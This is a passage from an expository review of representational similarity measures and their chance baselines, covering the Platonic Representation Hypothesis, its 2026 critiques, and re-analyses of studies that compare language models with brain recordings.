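To see the effect of width, suppose that X and Y contain independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The true covariance between any neuron in X and any neuron in Y is then exactly zero. An estimate from n inputs will miss zero by a little, and the average squared miss is 1/(n−1). Linear CKA adds up the squares over all d_x·d_y pairs of neurons, so positive and negative misses can't cancel:

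E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n−1), where C = X_cᵀY_c / (n−1)

The CKA score also depends on the denominator. For Gaussian data of width d, a standard result about sample covariances gives the average of ‖X_cᵀX_c/(n−1)‖² as d(n+d)/(n−1). If both systems have width d, the expected score is therefore roughly

[d²/(n−1)] / [d(n+d)/(n−1)] = d/(n+d)

This divides one average by another, which is a good approximation when n and d are both large. Two unrelated systems score about 0.5 when each has as many neurons as there are inputs, and about 0.8 when each has 4,096 neurons and there are 1,024 inputs.

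Real neurons correlate with one another, which lowers the baseline. For Gaussian data, the calculation still works if d is replaced with the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along a separate direction. The effective dimension is d when the variance is spread evenly and 1 when it all lies along a single line. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports it for a range of vision networks shown 1,854 photographs. It was about 47 for one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and about 476 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone, although both have 1,024 neurons in the layer used. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score between two unrelated networks would be about 0.04 if both had CLIP's effective dimension and about 0.32 if both had DINOv2's, so knowing the width alone is not enough to correct the score.

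Width also inflates the score when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues consider two systems whose true CKA, with unlimited data, is 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and lie nearly at right angles to each other. Both similarity tables then have large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the systems represent. The distance-based version of CKA has a similar problem when σ is very small, because every input then resembles only itself. When the researchers compared real vision and language models with a very small σ, raw scores were close to 1, but for most pairs they were indistinguishable from chance.

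Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. If X and Y are independent, the k neighbours of an input in Y are a random draw from the other n−1 inputs, so the expected overlap is

E[mKNN] = k / (n−1)

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and it doesn't depend on the width. The number of inputs matters much more. In the four-animal example, where k = 1 and n = 4, the chance level is 1/3, so the score of 0.5 is unimpressive.

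In the simulations, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated data because a correlation subtracts the average dissimilarity. Linear predictivity should also average about zero for unrelated systems if the test recordings are truly separate from the training recordings.

The number of layers matters because researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. They often compare every layer of model A with every layer of model B and report the highest score. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, that is M = L_A·L_B comparisons, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on its expected value:

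E[max] ≤ μ + C·σ·√(log M)

In this formula, μ is the average chance score for one pair of layers, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The limit grows slowly, with √(log M) rising from about 1.2 for two models with 2 layers each to about 3.1 for two with 128 layers each. The true inflation can be smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other and don't count as fully separate attempts. But larger models usually have more layers and wider ones, so a plot of raw best-layer scores against model size can rise even if the models have not become more alike.

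### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on assumptions about the data, and each one covers only a single measure. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance level directly, by destroying the pairing between the two tables and scoring them again:

1. Compute the score s_obs for the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the response to a dog in X may now line up with the response to a lawnmower in Y, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times. Each table keeps its width and the correlations among its neurons.
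3. Sort the observed score and the K shuffled scores into one list. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s_obs, add 1 and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1: s_cal = max((s_obs − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

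A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while the same raw score with a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.56.

If the researcher reports only the highest score among many layer pairs, the shuffling has to include that selection. Each shuffle applies one new order to all the layers of model B, recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the highest. The researcher then compares the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. In the simulations, the resulting scores still rose with the number of layers.

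When two systems are unrelated, the calibration method gives a score above zero at most 5% of the time. For CKA, it also closely matched a correction that other researchers had derived mathematically, without needing a derivation. The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so the shuffling has to keep related inputs together. Rising trends in CKA and neighbour overlap had both been evidence that vision and language models are converging. After calibration, the trend in CKA largely disappeared, but the one in neighbour overlap remained.

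The procedure removes only agreement due to chance. The grass detector's match with a dog detector is not due to chance, so the procedure would not remove it, however much shuffling it did.

### Features that carry little variance

RSA, CKA and linear regression all give the most weight to whatever makes a system's activity vary most, but a feature that matters a great deal to what the system does may account for little of that variation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with small networks from an earlier study by the same group. Each network learned to classify lists of binary values in two independent ways, one based on an easy feature, which was a linear function of the input, and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear feature. The networks classified every new example correctly in both ways.

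In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, although the output step used both in the same way, for simple linear classification.

The imbalance skewed the RSA scores. In one comparison, networks trained to compute both features looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. In another, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. So the highest-scoring pairs were not the ones whose computations had the most in common.

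One cause is the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features early, and features learned early account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Another cause is that networks can represent the same nonlinear feature in ways that no linear map can convert into one another. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One network might have a neuron for "only the first input is on" and another for "only the second is on", and add their outputs to get the answer. This network responds identically when both inputs are off and when both are on. Another network might have a neuron for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and subtract the second neuron's output from the first's. It responds identically to the two cases where a single input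 is on, but differently to "both off" and "both on". The two networks always give the same answer, but their distance tables rank the pairs of inputs in exactly opposite orders, so the RSA score between them is −1.

This also creates a problem for noise ceilings, which many researchers estimate by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people compute the same thing in incompatible ways, neither person's brain activity will predict the other's well on that feature, and the ceiling will be too low. A model could then reach the ceiling while missing something important that both people compute. Lampinen and colleagues cite language comprehension as a case where people share a few dimensions of brain activity but most of the predictable variation within one person lies outside them.

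Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption as a limiting case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the corresponding result in the ordinary calculation. A computer working this way could carry out the same steps as another computer while its internal states looked unrelated to the other's under any of the four measures. Low similarity therefore can't prove that two systems compute different things. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for practical use, and they suggest that this may hint at the kind of practical constraint that leads brains and networks to use simpler formats.

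It is debatable whether the imbalance is a flaw in the measures. The easy feature drives half of the network's behaviour, so networks that share it are partly alike. But the analysis can't give a complete list of what a system computes. Weighting every direction equally would not fix this, since most directions in a network's space can be noise. Intervening on the network helps, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with the same analyses. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising a system's behaviour as fully as possible and working back to the representations.

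Because of this imbalance, a similarity score can understate or overstate how far a network and a person share concepts. They could share the concept of a dog but score low because they represent it differently, or score high without sharing it because both respond strongly to something simpler, such as whether a picture shows an animal.

### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Neuroscientists often compare many networks on linear predictivity and treat the highest-scoring one as the best model of the brain. Avitan and Golan tested whether this kind of comparison identifies the right model. They used human judgements rather than brain recordings because the noise in judgements is easier to simulate. The judgements came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out.

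For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a table of weights, W, to 4.5 million of these judgements. W transformed the network's activity, X, into XW, and was chosen so that the two most similar photographs in each set of three would be the pair that people left together. Predictions improved for every network. A vision transformer trained to classify images rose from 54% correct to 59%, CLIP from 48% to 60%, and the weakest network from 37% to 51%. Guessing would give 33%. After fitting, several networks with different architectures and training did about equally well.

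To test the method, Avitan and Golan used one fitted network to simulate human choices about new sets of three photographs, with enough randomness to match human inconsistency. (A person's choice agrees with the majority of other people about 68% of the time.) They then fitted new weights from scratch for all 20 original networks, including the one that had generated the choices, and checked which best predicted simulated choices about photographs not used in the fitting. If the method works, the generating network should predict them best. They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data.

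With a few thousand simulated judgements, the network that generated them was identified as the best match less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 judgements, a number Avitan and Golan describe as typical of small-scale experiments, and below 80% with 4.2 million. In many of the errors, CLIP was identified as the best match for judgements that another network had generated.

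The number of adjustable weights did not explain the failures, because giving every network the same number made no difference. A better explanation is that the fitting erased much of what distinguished the networks. It moved all of them towards the same human-like geometry, and the networks that had to move furthest were the hardest to identify afterwards. Even the type of training, such as learning from labels or from captions, became difficult to identify. With 30 networks in the contest, the winner had the right type in only about 74% of cases.

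Restricting the weights makes it easier to identify the network that generated the data but reduces predictive accuracy, so the method that predicts best is the worst at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan caution that their result is about behaviour and that the trade-off could be milder or more severe for brain recordings. Real experiments are harder still because the true model, the human mind, is never among the candidates.

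Adding more data of the same kind helped less and less. The researchers suggest that specially chosen stimuli would help more, particularly ones for which the networks make different predictions.

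## Whether models are converging on each other

Researchers who say that models are converging claim that the representations of separately trained networks become more similar as the networks become larger or more capable. This is a stronger claim than that the representations are similar. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". It says this happens even when the networks have different training objectives (such as predicting the next word), different training data and different modalities (types of data, such as images or text).

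The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on enough of them recover something about the objects shown or described.

### The vision and language experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training images. They grouped the models by how many of a varied set of image tasks each could solve, then measured how often models in the same group agreed on which photographs were nearest neighbours. The models that solved most of the tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak models were more varied.

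Comparing a vision model with a language model is harder because they can't take the same input. The researchers took captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. They scored the match by mutual nearest neighbours, using 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each, and kept the highest score from any combination of layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the experiment with three families of language model and five of vision model, making 204 model pairs. Some of the vision models had learned from labelled photographs, some from photographs alone, and the CLIP models from photographs with captions.

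The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. Language models that matched a vision model more closely did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

But the highest score was 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

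### Why networks might end up alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, the first of which they call multitask scaling. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats could rely on ears, body shape or the furniture in the background. If it also has to name the breed, judge the distance and say what the dog is doing, fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word of any text involves many tasks at once, so few representations should work for large language models.

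Another cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. The last cause is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens as networks grow.

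This assumes that different objectives favour the same representation. Huh and colleagues accept that the assumption may not hold for specialised systems, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

They also suggest what the shared representation might be. Some networks learn by telling pairs of things that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under ideal conditions, the inner product of two representations in such a network approaches, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two things:

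K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leashes in 1%, and both in 0.5%. Dogs and leashes then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their score is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. Two unrelated things would have a score of 0.

If every event corresponded to exactly one image and one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for images and text, and both kinds of learner would arrive at the same table. But many captions suit one photograph, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues expect the amount of information two modalities share to limit how closely their models agree. In a small test, agreement rose when they used longer and more detailed captions.

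The co-occurrence table can be checked for colour. Researchers arranged colours according to which ones occur near each other in small photographs. This arrangement roughly matched the one in language models trained on text, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colours.

### Translating one model's vectors into another's

A similarity score measures how much two representations agree, but a working translation between them is a more demanding test. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a "strong" version of the hypothesis, that if two models share an objective and a modality, one can learn to translate between their representations without any examples of the same text in both. This resembles matching the words of two languages by comparing the shapes of the point clouds their word embeddings form.

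Their method, vec2vec, starts with one model's vectors for a million passages of text and another model's vectors for a million different passages. A network learns to convert vectors from either model into a common space and out again, under several requirements:

- The translated vectors must look like genuine ones to a second network, which learns to spot fakes.
- A vector converted into the common space and back to its own model's space must return close to where it started, and so must one translated into the other model's space and back.
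- The inner products between pairs of vectors must survive translation.

In one test, dropping either the round trip between the two models or the rule about inner products reduced the method's accuracy to zero.

The researchers translated the vectors of 65,536 new texts. In batches of 8,192, they checked whether each translated vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same text. Across five models, this was true for 82% to 100% of the texts, while a random guess would be right once in 8,192. Some pairs were easy because both models had started from the same older network, so their vectors matched without translation. In the other pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so the method had found a real correspondence.

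The method worked much less well on text that was less like its training data. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for pairs of models without a common starting network. Accuracy also varied widely between text models and CLIP, which learned partly from images, ranging from 0% to 72%. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, accuracy fell to 1%, but 50,000 were enough for 81%. The result is good evidence that text models built for the same purpose share much of their geometry, at least for ordinary text, but it is little evidence either way on whether vision and language models do.

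### Changing one cause at a time

Large models differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference matters, so Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Networks never received the coordinates, only numbered cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross.

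Networks trained on a single type of question arranged the cities very differently from one another. Those trained on distances produced thread-like shapes, and those trained on compass directions produced scattered clusters. Networks trained on two or three types were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in their later layers, even when they had no type of question in common. A network trained on all seven types arranged the cities into a recognisable world map.

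This is the clearest support for multitask scaling, because the networks that converged were trained on different tasks about the same world. Park calls the evidence partial because all the networks had the same architecture.

Park then trained the seven-task network further to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After training on distance questions alone, the network could answer only distance questions about the new cities. When the training mix included distance questions, errors in recovering the new cities' positions were nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. So a network that has a shared geometry for familiar cases may still fail to fit new ones into it.

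In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict what a simulated scene, such as a maze or a piece of rope, would look like after an action. They kept the task fixed but had each world model see the scene through a different ready-made vision model. The world models whose vision model was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, mostly grew more alike during training. One that used ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed very different from the rest.

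The ResNet version was the least similar even in the point maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, about as often as three of the transformer versions. Its worse performance on most of the tasks may therefore not fully explain the gap. Sharing an objective and environment did not overcome the difference in how the scene reached the predictor.

### What remains after the corrections

In 2026 several groups reanalysed the original vision and language results. Gröger and colleagues used their shuffling method to remove the agreement expected by chance, then checked how strongly each similarity measure still correlated with the language models' ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours.

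The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They describe it as refining the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rather than refuting it.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether those neighbourhoods are really local. In a collection of 1,000 photographs divided into 100 categories of ten, each photograph has nine others in its category, so two models that know only the categories will list the same nine nearest neighbours. With a million photographs in the same 100 categories, each has 9,999 others in its category, and two models that choose nine of them in unrelated ways will agree on about one choice in a thousand.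 Shared categories alone can therefore produce high agreement in a small collection, but high agreement in a large one requires the models to share finer detail.

Koepke and colleagues ran this experiment with real data, increasing the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when measured with ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when measured with one. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a large collection doesn't eliminate all agreement. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

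The score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level in a collection of 15 million, which a defender of convergence could cite as evidence. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Most of the surviving matches were also near-duplicate images that their filter had missed. A stronger objection to their test is that it can count two reasonable choices as a disagreement. For example, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

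They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether the original trend has continued. They found that agreement with vision has levelled off when ability is measured by reasoning and general knowledge. A line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement scores less accurately than the average of those scores did. The trend partly continued on two measures of ability closer to next-word prediction.

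On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. It reached only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which ranks every distance between items. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words. When distances were ranked within a single category, agreement was 77–85% of the level between two vision models, higher than for the ranking as a whole. This fits less neatly with the idea that the models share only coarse structure.

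This weakens the claim that vision and language models are approaching the same representation more than the claim that they share concepts. "Dog" is a fairly coarse category, and two people can share it while disagreeing about which two spaniels look most alike. But a model could also reach this coarse agreement by detecting grass rather than the animal.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives another objection to the Aristotelian reading. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that depends only on which items are related, while CKA is a global measure that depends on how strong the relations are. Because the measures differ in both ways, comparing them can't show that scale is what matters.

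They therefore built a global measure that ignores sizes. It joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models' trees have in common:

S = (number of shared links) / (n − 1)

In the earlier example of four animals, networks A and B both link the dog to the wolf and the dog to the cat. Network A also links the cat to the jellyfish, while network B links the wolf to the jellyfish. They share two of three links, so S is 0.67.

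All 204 model pairs scored above chance on this measure after calibration. The scores generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour scores was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its lengths in the two models diverge:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, each scaled to its model's overall spread, and a smaller τ makes the rule stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. With τ at 0.01, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained. Some of that loss is automatic, because any mismatch lowers the score. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more telling.

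You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both near and far, but much less on the exact distances between them. This contradicts the view that only local structure converges, although researchers on both sides agree that distances don't match.

Their tree is less global than it sounds, though. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so part of the close match with the nearest-neighbour scores is built in. The experiment also used the original 1,024 image–caption pairs, so the objection from *Back into Plato's Cave* applies to it too, and the result doesn't show whether the trees would still match in a collection of millions.

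### The structure of the world or shared training data

The remaining agreement is mostly about broad categories and which things go together. One explanation is that the shared categories are natural abstractions, meaning that they reflect how the world is organised. Dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble jellyfish in anatomy, movement and behaviour, so any learner with enough data would group dogs with wolves.

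The other explanation is that the models learned from data made by the same people. People choose what to photograph, post the pictures and often describe them, and much of the text used to train language models comes from the same websites. People photograph dogs with leads and lawns, and also mention them together in writing. Models trained on data that reflects these habits would resemble each other, and the resemblance could fade if the habits changed.

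Park's city experiment shows that a shared world can be enough to align the representations of networks trained on different tasks. But every question in that experiment was designed to depend on the cities' coordinates, and no one knows how much internet text depends on a single underlying structure. The colour result is also ambiguous. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so even statistics computed from pixels partly reflect human vision.

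Koepke and colleagues say in passing that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree about categories, but they don't test this. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry, that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Models might then converge because their developers have similar goals and use similar designs.

A useful test would compare models whose data come from the same world but not from the same people, such as one trained on images from automatic wildlife cameras and another trained on books. None of these studies included such a test. The results on long captions slightly favour shared data as the explanation, because vision and language models still arranged the finer details differently even when the captions described them. If the world itself led models to a single arrangement, richer descriptions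 should have brought them closer together than they did. Both explanations predict the agreement that researchers have found on broad categories.

### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

Under either explanation, models could agree with one another and still differ from people. If models are approaching a statistical summary of which things occur together, human concepts need not match it, because people also sort things by whether they can eat them, pick them up or be hurt by them. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it, such as warmth for a tick or echoes for a bat. They apply it to vision and language models, but it fits the difference between models and people just as well.

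If models agree because they share training data, they can also pick up the same accidental patterns from it. A hundred networks trained on photographs of dogs on lawns might all learn to detect grass instead of dogs, and they would then agree with one another almost perfectly. The bias towards simple solutions makes this more likely, because grass is easier to detect. Different language models also sometimes give the same wrong answer to a question.

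When two models agree with each other, comparing one of them with people also gives some information about the other. Suppose the two models' lists of distances correlate at 0.95, and the first model's list correlates at 0.5 with distances taken from human judgements. The second model's list must then correlate with the human list at between about 0.20 and 0.75. The 0.95 correlation alone puts no limit on how well either model matches people, so someone still has to compare at least one of them with human judgements or human brains.

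## Whether models are converging on the human brain

Neuroscientists usually compare networks with brains by fitting encoding models, which are regressions that predict recorded brain activity from a network's activity. A good score can mean that the network represents the stimulus much as the brain does, but it can also come from something trivial that both track, such as how many words arrived each second. If models are converging on the brain, scores must also rise as models become more capable. Researchers reported such a rise in 2021, but a 2026 re-analysis found that the result depended on how the original researchers had divided their data.

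### An encoding study step by step

One of the datasets in that dispute, which researchers call Pereira2018, holds fMRI recordings of ten people reading short passages. In the larger of its two experiments, nine of them read 96 passages of four sentences. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and a pause of four seconds followed. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, fitted encoding models to these recordings in roughly this order:

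1. Estimate each voxel's response to each sentence, keeping only the voxels that a separate test has identified as responsive to language. The result is a table of 384 sentences by 12,155 voxels.
2. Give the model the passage up to the end of the sentence in question and record its activity at every layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Turn the sentence's many vectors into one, because the scan gives only one response per sentence. The options are to take the last token's vector, to average all the vectors or to add them up.
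4. Set some of the sentences aside as the test set.
5. For each layer, fit the regressions on the remaining sentences, score them on the test set, and average over voxels and then over people.
6. Repeat with other sentences as the test set, and report the layer with the highest average score.

Several of these steps involve choices that change the result. At step 3, for example, the last token of every sentence is a full stop, and using its vector favoured unidirectional models such as GPT-2, which use only the words so far, over bidirectional models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides. The unidirectional model scored significantly higher in 51% of the comparisons on these passages with this choice, but in fewer than 10% with averaging or adding the vectors of all the tokens. The choice at step 4 mattered even more.

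### The result from 2021

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most cited study of this kind, which compared 43 models on three datasets. The models included transformers, smaller recurrent networks (an older design that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary) and static word vectors like GloVe. The datasets were the passages described above, ECoG recordings of five people who read 52 eight-word sentences, and fMRI recordings of five people who listened to eight stories.

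GPT-2 XL predicted the brain recordings best. On one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance, meaning that it predicted the recordings as well as their noise allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain, too, relies on prediction to understand language. Untrained transformers with random weights also scored surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the architecture by itself might favour brain-like computation.

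Other groups built on this work using the same datasets. One reported high scores for models trained on about as much text as a child encounters. Another reported that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the scores. A third followed up on the result with random weights and proposed viewing the brain's language system as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder.

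### Nearness in time

Hadidi and colleagues found that Schrimpf and colleagues, and several groups that followed them, had used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the test set at random in step 4. The regression could therefore train on the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage and then predict the response to the second. Most encoding studies instead hold out a continuous stretch of the recording, such as whole passages.

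This matters because brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can benefit from the resemblance if it gives similar vectors to neighbouring sentences. To measure the benefit, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language at all. Each sentence in the experiment has its own entry in a long vector, and a blur spreads some of its value to neighbours in the same passage. The four sentences of a passage might receive these values, with zeros in the entries for every other passage:

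(1, 0.6, 0.1, 0), (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 1, 0.6), (0, 0.1, 0.6, 1)

If the second sentence is in the test set, the regression predicts responses close to those for the first and third. If the whole passage is in the test set, its four entries are all zero in the training data, and the regression can't predict anything about it. The baseline therefore scores zero under whole-passage splits.

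Under shuffled splits, this baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues also calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for:

Ω = 1 − [R²(baseline + GPT-2 XL) − R²(baseline)] / R²(GPT-2 XL)

R² is the share of variation in the test recordings that a regression explains. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 10%, the baseline explains 9%, and a regression that uses both explains 11%. GPT-2 XL then adds 2 points to the baseline's 9, a fifth of the 10 it explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 80%. The table gives the real figures, along with those for a different set of simple baselines that Hadidi and colleagues tested with proper splits.

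| Dataset | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that nearness in time covers (shuffled splits) | Share that position, word rate and static vectors cover (proper splits) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI) | over 80% | over 85% |
| Sentences (ECoG) | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories (fMRI) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Shuffling inflated some scores more than others, so it also distorted comparisons. On the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored well under shuffled splits, but its middle layers did best when the researchers held out whole passages. The two patterns of layer scores had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86. With proper splits, unidirectional transformers no longer consistently beat bidirectional ones or recurrent networks.

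The link with next-word prediction also weakened. It remained significant on all three datasets only when the comparison included the two sets of static word vectors, which predict both words and brain activity poorly. Two outliers like these are enough to change the slope of a fitted line. Among the models that take context into account, the correlation was not significant on any dataset when each model used its best-performing way of combining tokens.

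### Position, word rate and static vectors

GPT-2 XL still predicted brain activity when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories. To examine what explained this remaining success, they used a second baseline that encodes a sentence's position in its passage (or a word's position in its sentence) and, for the two fMRI datasets, the number of words the person read or heard for each brain measurement. For the passages, they added GloVe's fixed word vectors.

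On the sentences and the stories, position and word rate alone did about as well as GPT-2 XL. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple baselines significantly improved prediction in about 3.4% of the voxels for the passages, about 4.7% of the electrodes for the sentences and none of the regions for the stories. Three other language models gave similar results. Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what GPT-2 XL with random weights explained, so there is little reason to think the transformer architecture itself performs brain-like computation.

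The question of shared concepts depends partly on which baseline explains GPT-2 XL's success. GloVe vectors contain information about meaning, since they place related words such as "dog" and "wolf" close together. If these vectors explained that success, the model and the brain could still share something about word meanings, though a lookup table would share it too. But GloVe added nothing to position and word rate on the sentences and stories. It added something on the passages, but position and word rate already covered about 55% of what GloVe explained. These recordings therefore provide little clear evidence of shared word meaning.

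A word's position in the sentence is also an ambiguous signal. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who first described this thought it reflected the process of building up the sentence's meaning. If so, a baseline that counts words would score well because it tracks a real linguistic process. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of position from that process with their data.

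They also list reasons why the comparison may be unfair to language models. The datasets are small, and large models overfit small datasets more easily than simple baselines do. The stories contain rare and complex sentence structures by design, and GPT-2 XL explained so little of the variation there that the percentage in the table is unstable. They restrict their conclusions to these three datasets and say the finding does not mean the whole field has failed. Of 28 encoding studies they reviewed on other datasets, only one had used shuffled splits. They call the wider literature mixed but leaning positive on whether better next-word prediction goes with better brain scores. The positive results often come from larger samples and longer, more natural stories.

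The preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a more negative result on three other datasets, including the radio-story recordings of Zada and colleagues. None of its 146 final comparisons passed. To pass, a model's activity had to beat both a simple baseline and the best of several tougher controls, such as random numbers with the same number of dimensions or the model's own activity shifted in time. It also had to pass three further tests, one of which compared the model's pattern of scores across brain areas with another brain's pattern.

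There are two reasons to give this result less weight. The model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons, so there was little success for the controls to explain away. And when Jia replaced the model's activity with one patient's brain activity on the radio-story recordings, that also failed the pattern test, so the model's failure on the test means little.

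### Three languages and three formats

Other experiments provide better evidence for alignment. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language: 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from a multilingual version of BERT, each time holding out one of nine ten-minute stretches for testing.

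In all three languages, the predictions were better than chance in regions across the brain, including the classical language areas of the temporal and frontal lobes. Many of these regions were the same for all three groups. This result counts against the explanation that the correspondence reflects some peculiarity of English or of models trained on it.

The scores were small, however. Averaged over a large brain network, the highest correlation between predicted and recorded activity was about 0.04, which corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variation before any correction for noise. The best-predicted area was the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. BERT receives only text, so its score there may reflect the timing of the words more than their meaning.

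Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model and the brain process language in the same way, but found few. Earlier studies had reported that deeper layers of a model match brain areas that handle more abstract information. Yang and colleagues found no such progression in any of the three languages, and most pairs of layers predicted most regions equally well. Static word vectors predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better.

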